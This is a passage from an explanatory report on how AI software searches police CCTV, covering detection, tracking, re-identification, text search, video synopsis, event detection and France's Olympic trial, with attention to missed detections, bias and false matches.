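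Detection accuracy is harder to judge on infrared footage. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a small detector on thermal images, which record heat. Frames from one recording look nearly the same, so a detector can score well if it was trained on frames next to those in the test. When the researchers used separate blocks of recording for training and testing, the detector's recall (the share of people it found) fell from 32.7 to 12.3 per cent at the same false-alarm target. A standard YOLO detector found 54.5 per cent under the stricter test.

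Most night-time CCTV records reflected infrared light rather than heat, so results from thermal cameras do not apply to it directly. *OpenVeil* (2026) describes software for masking people in video from fixed cameras in barns. Its tests could not measure how well the software detects people in infrared, because none of the 284 night frames a reviewer checked contained a person.

Detectors also score lower in real fog than in artificial fog. *FRFDet* (2026) reports that a detector called TOOD scored 51.4 on HazyDet, a set of drone images with mostly artificial haze, but 25.8 on a companion set of real foggy images. Other detectors' scores fell by a similar amount. For rain, Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the heaviest artificial streaks reduced recall by at most 11 per cent on one set of images but by almost 100 per cent on another, where the streaks were much longer relative to the people.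 A figure for performance in rain is therefore of little use without the size of the people in the picture.

### Whom detectors miss more often

Age makes the largest difference. Li and colleagues found that the eight detectors missed 41 per cent of children by day and 63 per cent at night, far higher rates than for adults. Children's smaller size in the picture probably explains much of the gap. The sample had only 591 children, but the gap was significant for every detector. This is another reason to set a low threshold when searching for a missing child.

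The detectors found women and men equally well by day, but at night they missed 37 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men. Li and colleagues did not establish why.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, and three of their four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark built to test fairness, found that people with the darkest skin were missed most often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used FACET's images to compare lighting conditions. Its detector was better at detecting lighter-skinned people than darker-skinned people in good light, but about equally good at detecting both in dim light.

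The results for faces more consistently suggest that detectors do worse on darker skin. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled 16,256 photographs and trained a face detector on them. Two versions trained on data that included Black people's faces found about 86 per cent of those faces and 89 to 92 per cent of other groups' faces. When the researchers left Black people's faces out of training, the detector found 83.5 per cent of them. One person assigned all the ethnic labels by appearance. The photographs also excluded extremely small, blurred or hidden faces, so the gap could be different on poor CCTV footage.

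*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reported error rates of 9.7 per cent for people with darker skin and 8.5 per cent for people with lighter skin on deliberately degraded images, with more errors for both groups in dim light. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) found that every model it tested performed worse on people with darker skin. The difference in precision disappeared in dim images, but this is not much of an improvement if detection became worse for everyone.

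There is much less evidence on clothing. Venkat and Anjali found that two detectors rarely marked a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, but this finding came from a few drone clips. None of these studies measured how dark clothes affect detection in night-time CCTV.

Detection also depends on a person's posture and which parts of the body are hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often missed people who were seen from the side or had their legs together. At a threshold of 0.5, a hidden knee or ankle raised ALFNet's miss rate by about 30 percentage points, while a hidden eye raised it by about 5. Software may therefore be more likely to miss a robber whose legs are hidden behind a parked car than one whose face is covered.

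### Misses that nobody sees

An officer can reject a false detection shown on screen, but the software shows nothing when it misses a person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a human reviewer cannot catch this mistake, because a frame where the detector failed looks the same as an empty one. *OpenVeil* describes the same limitation in its own review tool, where checking detections cannot reveal people the software missed.

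Missed detections matter more in a criminal investigation, which may depend on one person in one clip, than in casual uses such as counting a shop's customers. If the shop's detector misses one customer in ten, the total is still roughly right and the owner can correct for the shortfall.

Footage of a person the software misses may help the defence. Suppose police arrest a man who says he was at a bus stop half a mile away when a shop was robbed. A camera covers the stop, but he is small and dark in the picture, and a software search for his clothing finds nothing. An officer could take the empty result as evidence against his alibi, although the footage supports it. The software might also miss a second man running from the shop. Police cannot disclose such footage to the defence if they do not know what it shows.

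A man crossing the view appears in hundreds of frames, and detecting him in one may be enough for an officer to notice him. But if the detector misses him in one frame, it is likely to miss him in the next, because the same shadow or parked car usually hides him in both. On the worst camera tested by Kafetzakis and colleagues, two-thirds of the people were each missed in more than half of the frames they appeared in.

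Lowering the threshold recovers a missed person only if the detector gave them a low-scoring box. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's darkest images, average precision was almost zero across all thresholds, so there was almost nothing to recover. They recommend that suppliers report recall separately for night, rain and other conditions, at the threshold customers will use.

Police can also check their own search by watching a random sample of the footage in which the software found nobody. If they watch 300 one-minute clips and see nobody, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such clips contains a person. The 400 hours from the robbery make 24,000 one-minute clips. If the software found nobody in 20,000 of them, as many as 200 could still contain someone, possibly including the man at the bus stop.

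## Following a person or vehicle across cameras and searching by description

A detector finds people in single frames. To show detectives where a robber went, software has to match the detections of him from frame to frame on one camera, and then from one camera to the next. If nobody has a usable picture of the robber, the software can search by description instead.

### Joining boxes into a track

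For each new frame, most tracking software estimates each person's speed from their last few positions and predicts where their box will be. It then pairs these predictions with the detector's new boxes, choosing the pairs that fit best by position, overlap, appearance or a mixture of these. A box that matches a prediction extends that person's track, and a box that matches none starts a new track. If a track has no matching box, the software keeps it open for perhaps a second before dropping it.

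Tracking gets harder as the frame rate falls. On the camera opposite the shop, a walking man's successive boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.80 at 25 frames a second and 0.28 at five. At one frame a second they do not overlap at all, so the match depends on the tracker's prediction of his position, which fails if he stops or turns.

Tracking software can also swap two people's identities when they meet. Suppose the robber, walking right along the pavement, meets an accomplice walking left and hands him a bag, and then both men turn back. While one man hides the other, the detector may return only one box. When both boxes reappear, software that relies on movement predicts that the men have walked past each other, so it attaches each man's track to the other. Comparing their appearance could prevent this if one man wore a pale coat, but might not if both wore dark jackets at night.

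One missed frame can cause an error. Suppose the detector misses the robber as he passes a doorway, just as a customer steps out of it. The only box near the robber's predicted position is the customer's, so the software adds the customer to the robber's track. When the detector finds the robber again, the software gives him a new track.

Keeping lost tracks open for longer helps the software resume tracking a man after he walks behind a van, but it also gives the software more time to attach his track to someone else. A broken track mostly wastes time, because the same man appears several times in the results. A swapped track can mislead an investigation, since it may begin with a robber leaving a shop and end with a stranger getting into a car. A reviewer who checks only the first image would confirm it, so it is safer to watch the whole track.

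### Matching people between cameras

There are usually gaps between cameras, so the software cannot predict exactly where a person will reappear. Instead, it compares people's appearance, which is called re-identification. The software cuts out the box around the robber and resizes it, commonly to 256 pixels tall and 128 wide. His figure was 210 pixels tall and 60 wide, so resizing roughly doubles its width without adding detail. A neural network turns the resized image into an embedding, a list of often around a thousand numbers. The software measures the distance between this embedding and those of people on the other cameras, then lists those people with the nearest first.

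The network learns what to compare from groups of three images: a person, the same person on another camera, and somebody else. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, gives the usual training penalty:

penalty = max(0, distance to same person − distance to other person + margin)

If the same person is at a distance of 0.6, the other person is at 0.7 and the margin is 0.3, the penalty is 0.2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, which is zero when the other person is at least 0.3 further away than the same person.

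*A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes how researchers test such software. They collect small pictures of individual people and label each with the person's identity and the camera. They then take one picture, the query, and search a gallery of others for the same person, usually counting only matches from a different camera.

Two measures are common. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the first result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean, over all searches, of each search's average precision, calculated as for detectors. Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of the robber, and one search puts them in positions 1, 4 and 10 while another puts them in positions 2, 3 and 4. Only the first search counts as a success for rank-1 accuracy, but the second has the higher average precision.

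| Positions of the robber's pictures | First result correct? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 10 | Yes | (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.60 |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.64 |

Rank-1 accuracy over the two searches is 50 per cent and mAP is 62 per cent. The second search counts as a failure at rank 1, but it would be more useful to an officer reconstructing a route.

Scores are high when the training and test pictures come from the same cameras. The model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reached 96.5 per cent at rank 1 on Market-1501, a set of pictures from six cameras on a Beijing campus, and 86.8 per cent on MSMT17, which has 15 cameras and more varied weather and light.

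Such tests are easier than a police search. In one recent benchmark, the gallery holds about 25 pictures of each person, and a search succeeds if any one of them ranks first. The person is also always in the gallery. In an investigation, the person sought may not have passed any of the other cameras, but the software can still produce a ranked list with somebody else at the top.

### New cameras, changed clothes and infrared

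Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) built that benchmark, AT-USTC, for *Towards Anytime Retrieval* by filming 270 volunteers over 21 months with eight colour and eight infrared cameras. They used half of the volunteers for training and half for testing. The models they tested included CLIP-ReID, which adapts a general image model to re-identification. In *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP-ReID on PRCC and LTCC, two other datasets, in which people change clothes.

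The table shows CLIP-ReID's rank-1 accuracy before and after each change. The "before" figures are for colour pictures of people in the same clothes, from the dataset the model was trained on.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New cameras (AT-USTC to Market-1501) | 96.4% | 73.9% |
| New cameras (AT-USTC to CUHK03) | 96.4% | 27.9% |
| Different clothes (AT-USTC) | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Different clothes (PRCC) | 100% | 61.5% |
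| Different clothes (LTCC) | 84.7% | 36.2% |
| Colour to infrared (AT-USTC) | 96.4% | 42.3% |
| Colour to infrared and different clothes (AT-USTC) | 96.4% | 27.4% |

A network can learn the angles, colours and backgrounds of the cameras it trained on, and so do worse on footage from new ones. Balasubramanian trained CLIP-ReID on MSMT17 and measured a mean average precision of 66 per cent there, 51 on Market-1501 and 39 on GRID, which comes from eight cameras in an underground station. Low resolution, poor light and crowds explain part of the drop on GRID. But Market-1501 is easier than MSMT17, so the lower score there is good evidence that unfamiliar cameras themselves reduce accuracy.

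Police rarely have labelled images from a shop's own cameras to train a model on, so scores on cameras the model was not trained on are the better guide to how well it will work. Those scores still come mostly from footage of university campuses. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025) lists one small dataset from a real CCTV network, in an airport arrivals hall.

Adding more people to the training data may help less than adding more varied pictures of each person. Li, Lu and colleagues trained the same network twice, once on 135 people from the AT-USTC dataset and once on 1,041 from MSMT17, then tested both versions on five other datasets. The version trained on fewer people averaged 35 per cent at rank 1, compared with 24 per cent for the other. AT-USTC's training pictures came from an average of 40 different occasions or scenes per person.

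A person who changes clothes is hard to find again because clothing is the easiest thing to match. If everyone in the training pictures keeps the same clothes on, the network can match them by clothing and may learn little else. When the robber takes off his jacket, the search may rank a stranger in a similar jacket above him. Xiao and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in CLIP-ReID's results. Their own model raised rank-1 accuracy for changed clothes on LTCC to 53.6 per cent, but its input in that test included the fact that the clothes had changed, which an officer would often not know. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) still describes the problem as open.

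Gait, the way a person walks, could be used instead of clothing to follow someone across cameras, but in one test the models were too inaccurate to do this through a town. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 people walking up to 100 metres from the camera for *GaitFace*, and tested four gait models trained on other footage. The best model ranked the correct person first in 29 per cent of searches on average, and in 24 per cent when people wore a different jacket. Both figures are far better than chance, which would be about 1.4 per cent.

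Accuracy drops between colour and infrared mainly because the system is comparing two different kinds of picture. CLIP-ReID scored 72 per cent on AT-USTC when both pictures were infrared, but 42 per cent when one was in colour. If the robber passes several infrared cameras, an officer may do better to find the robber on one of them and use that picture to search the footage from the others.

The loss varies greatly between test sets. In *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* (2025), a model built for the task reached 86 per cent when searching colour pictures with an infrared one. The model in *Modality-Transition Representation Learning for Visible-Infrared Person Re-Identification* (2025) reached 77 per cent on another set. *OSLA* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set that mixes ground and aerial cameras. Searching with a colour picture, its model scored 46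 per cent on other colour pictures, 34 per cent on near-infrared ones, which night-time CCTV normally uses, and 11 per cent on thermal ones.

Low resolution may be easier to correct for than changed clothes, at least when the low resolution is simulated. *Resolution as a Direction* (2025) describes a correction for the shift in embeddings when a picture loses resolution. With a correction learned on one set of pictures, the correct match ranked first in 94 per cent of searches on low-resolution pictures from another set. However, researchers usually make low-resolution test pictures by shrinking good ones, which leaves out the noise, motion blur and compression of real CCTV.

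### Matching vehicles

Vehicle re-identification follows the same steps, from crop to ranked list, but angle matters more. Zakria, Deng and colleagues explain in *Trends in Vehicle Re-identification Past, Present, and Future* (2021) that a person's clothes usually look similar from the front and the side, but the front, side and rear of a car share almost no visible features. Two different cars seen from the same angle can look more alike than two views of one car.

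If the robber leaves in a white van, one camera may record its front and the next its rear. To match the two pictures, the software must have learned which fronts and rears go together. Even then, it can usually establish only that both show the same type of van, and thousands of identical vans may be on the road. To identify the robber's van, an officer needs to see a dent, a sticker, a roof rack or, best of all, a readable number plate. If the picture is too coarse to show any of these, the software's list of matches will contain vans of the right type in no useful order.

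Vehicles mostly stay on roads, which makes them easier to follow. If the van passes one junction at 9.43, the distance to the next junction and a plausible speed give a narrow period in which to look for it there.

### Searching by attribute or in free text

Witnesses provide descriptions more often than pictures. An attribute search returns the tracks that have every label the officer selects, such as "red upper clothing" or "backpack". The software assigns these labels from a fixed list when it indexes the footage.

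Each attribute added to a search excludes more strangers but can also exclude the robber. If the software labels each of his features correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a search on two attributes finds 81 per cent of his tracks and a search on five finds 59 per cent. Starting with one or two visible, uncommon features is usually better. The software's labels can also be less specific than the witness's description, so a jacket the witness calls maroon might be stored as red, brown or purple.

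Free-text search lets an officer type any description instead of choosing from a fixed list. It uses a vision-language model, which learns from pairs of pictures and captions to give a picture and a matching sentence similar embeddings. Balasubramanian reports that CLIP, which CLIP-ReID is built on, learned from about 400 million such pairs. When an officer types "man in a red jacket with a white carrier bag", the model converts the description into an embedding, and the software ranks the stored pictures by how close their embeddings are to it.

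The search ranks pictures by overall similarity, so a picture can come near the top even if it doesn't match part of the description. In *Improving Text-based Person Search via Part-level Cross-modal Correspondence* (2025), typical wrong results differed from the target in the colour of a garment or in whether the person had a bag, which are details an investigator might use to rule someone out.

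Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Resolution Semantic Transfer for Robust Text-to-Image Retrieval in Low-Resolution Surveillance*, measured how low resolution affects searches by written description. They used CUHK-PEDES, a public set of pedestrian pictures with written descriptions. Their baseline model ranked the right person first in 73 per cent of searches when the pictures were 384 pixels tall. When they shrank the pictures to 32 pixels tall and 16 wide, the figure fell to 56 per cent. A man on the shop's camera would appear that small at about six and a half times his original distance.

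The researchers then combined low resolution with compression, blur, low light and noise, and the baseline fell to about 50 per cent. Training on matched pairs of sharp and degraded pictures, together with other changes to the model, raised this to 57 per cent.

When the gallery contained pictures of different sizes, as a collection from many cameras would, the baseline scored 68 per cent. Mixed quality makes the search harder because a sharp picture of a stranger in a red jacket may match the description better than a blurred picture of the robber.

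Real searches are likely to be harder than these tests. The test pictures were already cropped to show one person, and the people who wrote the descriptions were looking at them. A witness describes someone from memory and may get the clothing wrong. These results also don't show how well a commercial product performs, because performance depends heavily on training. In Balasubramanian's tests, the original CLIP had an mAP of 0.1 per cent when matching people between cameras on MSMT17, and the adapted version had 66 per cent.

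Darkness affects attribute searches and free-text searches differently. An infrared camera records no true colour, and some street lamps give almost only yellow light, under which red and blue jackets can both look nearly black. An attribute model may then label the robber's red jacket as grey or black, so a search for red excludes him. A free-text search normally keeps him in the list but ranks him below people whose jackets look red, many of them from better-lit cameras. An officer who reviews only the first hundred results may therefore still miss him.

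*Decoupled Cross-Modal Alignment Network for Text-RGBT Person Retrieval and A High-Quality Benchmark* (2025) describes text search as highly sensitive to lighting and adds thermal images to help. Few towns have thermal cameras, so a more practical way to search night footage is to leave out colour and look for shapes, such as a backpack, a hood or a long coat. Shape can also mislead, as in one example from *Thinking Before Matching* where, after a severe change in lighting, the top result was the dark silhouette of a different person on a bicycle.

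### Why most results show the wrong person

Even an accurate search returns mostly the wrong people when the suspect appears in very few of the tracks. Suppose the detectives search 20,000 tracks, about as many as 17 minutes of footage from each of the 40 cameras would produce at the rate Cumbria reported, and the robber appears in 10 of them. If the search finds 90 per cent of his tracks and wrongly returns 2 per cent of everyone else's, it will return 9 tracks of the robber and about 400 of other people.

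| | Tracks searched | Share returned | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Other people | 19,990 | 2% | about 400 |
| Total | 20,000 | | about 409 |

Only 9 of the 409 results are correct, a precision of 2.2 per cent. The search is still useful, because an officer can check 409 clips in an afternoon but not 20,000. However, any single result almost certainly shows the wrong man. If the robber had never passed these cameras, the search would still have returned about 400 results, so an officer could not tell from the length of the list whether he had passed them.

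The false results also make it easy to construct a false route. With 400 of them across 40 cameras, there are ten per camera on average, so an officer who expects the robber to have gone towards the station will probably find someone similar on the way there. Several such sightings in a row may look like confirmation even if each shows a different man.

Time and place can shorten the list considerably. If a camera is 600 metres from the shop, a man running at 4 metres per second reaches it in two and a half minutes, and a man walking takes about seven. After correcting the recorder's clock, the detectives can first search that camera's footage from about 9.42 to 9.50. They can also start with the cameras on the side where he left the shop's view and leave out streets he could not have reached.

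Suppose these limits remove 90 per cent of the strangers' tracks and none of the robber's. The search then returns 40 of the roughly 2,000 strangers' tracks that remain, along with the same 9 correct results, and precision rises from 2.2 to 18 per cent. Limits on time and place work well because they don't depend on appearance, so they can remove people whom the search returned only because they look like the robber. But they would also exclude a robber who hid in a garden for an hour or got into a car, so the detectives should be ready to widen the search.

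More evidence of the same kind helps much less. Adding "dark trousers" to a search for a man in a dark jacket rules out few people on a winter evening. Searching with a second picture of the same jacket tends to return the same strangers, and so may using another company's re-identification software. Adding cameras may reveal more of the robber's route, but it also brings in more strangers. A high similarity score does not prove a match, since two men in the same jacket may both score highly. An unusual feature such as a torn sleeve or a large logo could rule out nearly all the strangers, if a camera was close enough to record it.

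## Video summaries and automatic event detection

Software can condense hours of footage into a short video, flag events such as a fight or an intrusion, or write an account of what the camera recorded. Detectives can use these tools when they don't yet know whom or what they are looking for and so can't search by description.

### How video synopsis works

Cutting the stretches where nothing moves shortens a recording. Video synopsis shortens it further by showing people filmed at different times in the same frame. In *Making a Long Video Short*, Rav-Acha, Pritch and Peleg (2006) reduced 22 seconds of street footage to 2 seconds, or 0.7 seconds in a more crowded version. Peleg later co-founded BriefCam, whose software Cumbria uses.

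The software first works out what the street looks like when it is empty. It takes each pixel's median value over a period, which is normally the colour of the pavement because each passer-by covers that spot only briefly. *Webcam Synopsis*, by Pritch, Rav-Acha and colleagues, used about four minutes of video at a time so that the background kept up with changes in daylight.

The software counts pixels that differ enough from this background as moving, and joins neighbouring ones within each frame and from one frame to the next. If the frames were stacked like a pack of cards, a walking man's pixels would form a slanting shape through the stack, which the researchers call a "tube". A tube resembles a track, but it holds the man's actual pixels instead of a series of boxes.

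The software then moves the tubes to new times, without changing where they are in the picture, and pastes them onto a shared background. To choose the times, it looks for the arrangement with the lowest cost:

total cost = activity lost + α × order disturbed + β × collisions

In the notation of Pritch and colleagues, slightly simplified, the cost of an arrangement M is:

E(M) = Σ Ea(b) + Σ [α Et(b, b′) + β Ec(b, b′)]

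The first sum covers every tube b, and the second covers every pair of tubes b and b′.

- Ea is the activity lost. If the synopsis leaves a tube out, the software adds up how much each of its pixels differed from the background.
- Et is the disturbance to the order of events. It is zero if two tubes start the same time apart as they did originally. Otherwise it is a fixed penalty multiplied by a closeness factor, which shrinks as the two get further apart in the synopsis.
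- Ec is the collision cost, which grows with the number of pixels where two tubes overlap and with how strongly both stand out there.

The user sets the weights α and β. A low β gives a denser video in which people may overlap. The software searches for a good arrangement by moving or removing one tube at a time.

### Three people who never met

Suppose a woman passes the convenience store at noon, a postman at 4 p.m. and the robber at 9.40 p.m. Each takes eight seconds to cross the view, and the synopsis can last up to ten seconds. The woman and the robber walk in the same direction along the near pavement, while the postman walks in the opposite direction along the far pavement.

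In this invented example, both weights are 1. The penalty is 30 for leaving someone out and also 30 for showing two people exactly on top of each other. The penalty for changed timing is 4 times the pair's closeness. Closeness is 1 for the woman and the robber if they overlap, 0.5 if he is two seconds behind her, and 0.25 for either of them with the postman.

| Arrangement | Activity lost | Order disturbed | Collisions | Total cost |
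|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three start together | 0 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| The robber starts two seconds later | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, without the postman | 30 | 2 | 0 | 32 |

The second arrangement best meets the software's criteria, so the synopsis shows the robber walking two seconds behind a woman while a postman approaches across the road. The three people appeared on camera at least four hours apart, but a viewer might conclude that the robber was following the woman and that the postman saw it.

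A synopsis can also hide a real connection. The closeness factor depends on where the tubes end up, so the penalty for separating two people almost disappears if the software places them far enough apart. An accomplice who walked ten seconds behind the robber might appear at the other end of the video. Rav-Acha and colleagues' method can also cut one person's path into pieces and play them simultaneously, which makes one person look like several.

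A synopsis helps viewers find what to watch, but the original recording is the evidence of when people were there and who was with them. Rav-Acha and colleagues proposed linking every pixel in the synopsis to its source, so that a viewer can click on a person and see them in the original recording.

A synopsis may leave some people out entirely. A man four times as far from the camera as another covers about a sixteenth as many pixels, so the software's penalty for omitting him is roughly a sixteenth as large. If the synopsis has a fixed length, the software drops small, distant figures first. For surveillance, Rav-Acha and colleagues suggest a version that keeps every moving object the software has found and allows a longer video.

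Even that version can lose a lookout who stands still for more than half of the four minutes, because the median background then includes him. Pritch and colleagues mark the moments when an object merges with the background or leaves it, and suggest adding person detection for people who matter even when they don't move.

### How software flags an event

The simplest event detection applies rules to the detector's boxes. An operator draws a zone on the picture, such as the railway line beside a platform, and the software raises an alert when a person's box enters it. Goonetilleke, Kapilan and colleagues (2018) included a basic boundary alarm of this kind in *Forensic Video Analytic Software*, an undergraduate project in Sri Lanka, and thought it would suit railway crossings. Another rule might report a bag that has had nobody near it for a minute.

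These rules can fail even when the detector is right. A camera flattens the scene, so the head and chest of a man on the platform may appear to be over the track behind him. A suitcase looks abandoned if its owner is standing just outside the picture. The software doesn't match bags to their owners, so a stranger walking past an abandoned bag can prevent the alert.

A fight is hard to define with a rule, so developers train a model on labelled clips of fights and other behaviour. Goonetilleke and colleagues' program looked for characteristic patterns of small image features in actions such as fighting, waving and clapping. Newer neural networks learn the patterns themselves, but they still need examples, and CCTV footage of real crimes is scarce.

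Anomaly detection avoids this problem by learning what is normal. The model might learn how fast and in which direction people usually move through each part of the view, or learn to predict the next frame. The further the footage departs from these patterns or predictions, the higher the anomaly score, and a score above a threshold triggers an alert.

However, unusual behaviour and criminal behaviour are often not the same. On a pavement where almost everyone walks, a man running for a bus gets a high score, while a robber who leaves a shop at a normal walking pace gets a low one.

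### Summaries written by language models

Some newer tools use vision-language models to describe footage in sentences. These models differ from the ones used in free-text search, which only measure how well a picture matches a phrase. The software takes frames from a clip at intervals and converts each into lists of numbers. A language model receives these with an instruction such as "describe what happens" and writes its answer piece by piece, choosing words that are likely given the frames and the text so far. For a long recording, the software can summarise short clips and then summarise the summaries.

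Software can miss an event when it samples frames or when it summarises them. If it samples one frame every ten seconds, a handover that lasts three seconds has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Even if the model detects a man pausing outside the shop at noon, it may leave him out of a one-page summary of the day, because its instructions don't mention that he returned at 9.40 to rob the shop.

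The model can also invent an event to connect separate frames. Suppose one frame shows a man at a shop counter and the next shows him outside with a carrier bag. The model may write that he bought something and left, when in fact a friend handed him the bag at the door. The false description reads as fluently as a correct one, so each sentence needs a timestamp, and an officer has to watch the footage at that point.

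Testing such a tool requires footage of known events, to count how many it misses, and uneventful footage, to count its false reports. Even a low rate of false reports can create a lot of work in a large search. If a model reported false events in 1 per cent of the 24,000 one-minute clips from the robbery, officers would have to check and rule out events in 240 clips.

The Northumbria researchers also warn that each AI system in a chain may carry over errors from the one before and make them worse, Police Professional reports.

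### What happened in France's live trial

France tested automatic event detection around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games under a temporary law. The software produced live alerts, which operators had to check within moments, and did not search recorded footage. The results are still useful for judging searches of recordings because the software had to handle real cameras, weather and crowds.

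The rules for the trial allowed eight types of event, which the French Senate lists as abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires. The Paris police, the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used software from Wintics, while Cannes used a product from Videtics.

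The Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), gives these counts. The SNCF figures cover 56 days across six events.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
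| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The software worked best on events that depended mainly on where people were or which way they were moving. It did much worse with abandoned objects. During the Olympics, 168 of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts were false, including 94 caused by station furniture and 35 by things like puddles and reflections. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only the other 21 relevant. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

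The results for fires and falls were worse than the table suggests. The fire detectors reacted to car lights, illuminated signs and sunlight on fountains. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls before the Games because the software confused people with any object of similar size, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person on the ground.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival, the software mistook outstretched arms and people scratching their noses for weapons, and it missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. It improved later in the year, when the town used lower cameras and better settings. At the Christmas market it detected soldiers' rifles, and officers who went to a fairground after an alert found a blunt katana won as a prize.

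Light, weather and camera position affected the results throughout. The software worked with infrared at night, but much less well. Operators had set it up in fine weather, and when heavy rain came at the start of the Olympics they had to switch off analysis on some cameras. It worked better in station corridors than in open spaces. Cameras nearer the scene generally gave fewer false alerts, and mounting them high to protect them from damage reduced the detail. However, crowd density estimates suffered when a camera was too close to show whole bodies.

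Even correct alerts were seldom useful. RATP judged only 14 of its 2,085 Olympic alerts operationally relevant, or about one in 150. Cannes received 37,194 alerts during its festival, and none of the 25,639 that staff processed required anyone to go to the scene. This was partly because police and security staff were already almost everywhere. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, called the technology interesting but thought it was too early to judge it from a trial under such conditions.

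The trial provided very little evidence about recall, because operators rarely checked what the software had missed. The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to stage events such as leaving a bag or entering a forbidden zone. In one small test at the Vaires-sur-Marne rowing and canoeing venue, it asked the police to check whether the two patrols the software had detected were the only ones to enter the zone that day, and they were.

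Operators also chose settings that limited the number of alerts. RATP set the speed that triggers a crowd-movement alert so high that it received none during the Olympics. Unlike someone monitoring live video, an officer searching a recording has time to lower the threshold and try again.

### How much time the software saves

The main argument for these tools is that they save time. Cumbria Constabulary says its staff searched 250 hours of footage in under two hours, which would previously have taken at least four days. One person would need 31 eight-hour days to watch it all at normal speed, so the force is presumably comparing the software with staff who skip or fast-forward. That comparison is fair if staff really work that way, but the saving is then much smaller than 250 hours.

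The government's example is the kidnapping case in which police got through 800 hours of footage in three hours. According to *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, this led to an early guilty plea. One person can watch less than 0.4 per cent of that footage in three hours at normal speed, so the software must have ruled out nearly all the rest. The plea shows that police found something important, but not how much they missed. A force or a minister is also more likely to publicise a search that succeeded.

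Broader claims are harder to check. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that the Home Office expects AI to free six million police hours a year, but that total combines CCTV analysis with disclosure, case files, crime recording, translation and transcription. The maker of S21 CCTV promotes its product on Forensic Focus as cutting hours of footage "down to the moments that matter", which nobody can measure.

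The time saved depends heavily on how many clips the software returns. The 400 hours of footage from the robbery contain about 720,000 objects. If a search returns clips of 300 of them and an officer spends ten seconds on each, checking takes 50 minutes. If it returns 2 per cent, or 14,400 clips, checking takes 40 hours. Before that, someone has to collect, convert and import the files, and the software has to process them. Processing may need little staff time, but detectives with a suspect at large still have to wait for it.

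The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* (2026) describes a study of three forces that each use the software differently. The College began the study in January 2026 with the consultancy Crest Advisory. They planned to use case studies to interpret the tools' effects, compare costs with benefits, taking into account the time needed to import footage, and produce standard measures for later evaluations. The study was due to finish in April 2026, but the College's project page still had no results in June, and a web and news search found none.

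PoliceAI's interim director, Alex Murray, says the centre will also explain how it evaluates the tools it chooses, in the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The Northumbria researchers want independent national evaluation of police AI beyond facial recognition.

Any such evaluation needs to measure missed sightings as well as time. A search that misses half of the robber's appearances leaves officers fewer clips to check, so it can look better on time alone than a search that finds them all. The College's stated aims cover costs, efficiency and the effect on investigations, but don't mention recall.

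## Searching for a face taken from CCTV

Matching clothes and build across cameras can show where the robber went, but not who he is. To identify him, police can search for his face among photographs of people they have arrested.

### Known faces and unknown faces

Police use face matching for two jobs. One is to find a known person in footage. For example, police looking for a missing girl may have a clear photograph of her from her parents. That photograph is the probe image, the one they search for. The gallery, the set of images the software compares it with, consists of faces from the CCTV. Suppose 50,000 tracks contain a visible face and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 of them to the photograph. An officer then has about 50 false clips to reject, and can use the girl's height, clothes and companions as well as her face.

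The other task is to identify an unknown person. The probe image is the poor CCTV still, and the gallery is the set of custody photographs on the Police National Database, which number about 19 million according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the database's software. The officers have never seen the robber in person, so they can check the results only against the still. Any false result can lead police to trace and question the wrong person.

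In ordinary security footage, faces may add little to the search for a known person. *TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) matched actors between cameras by body and face. In one set of videos, from eleven cameras around roads, car parks and entrances, the median face was 16 pixels tall, and adding faces to bodies raised mean average precision from 26.3 to 26.4 per cent. In another set, where the median face was 33 pixels tall, adding faces raised it from 62.6 to 63.0 per cent.

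### From a still to a candidate list

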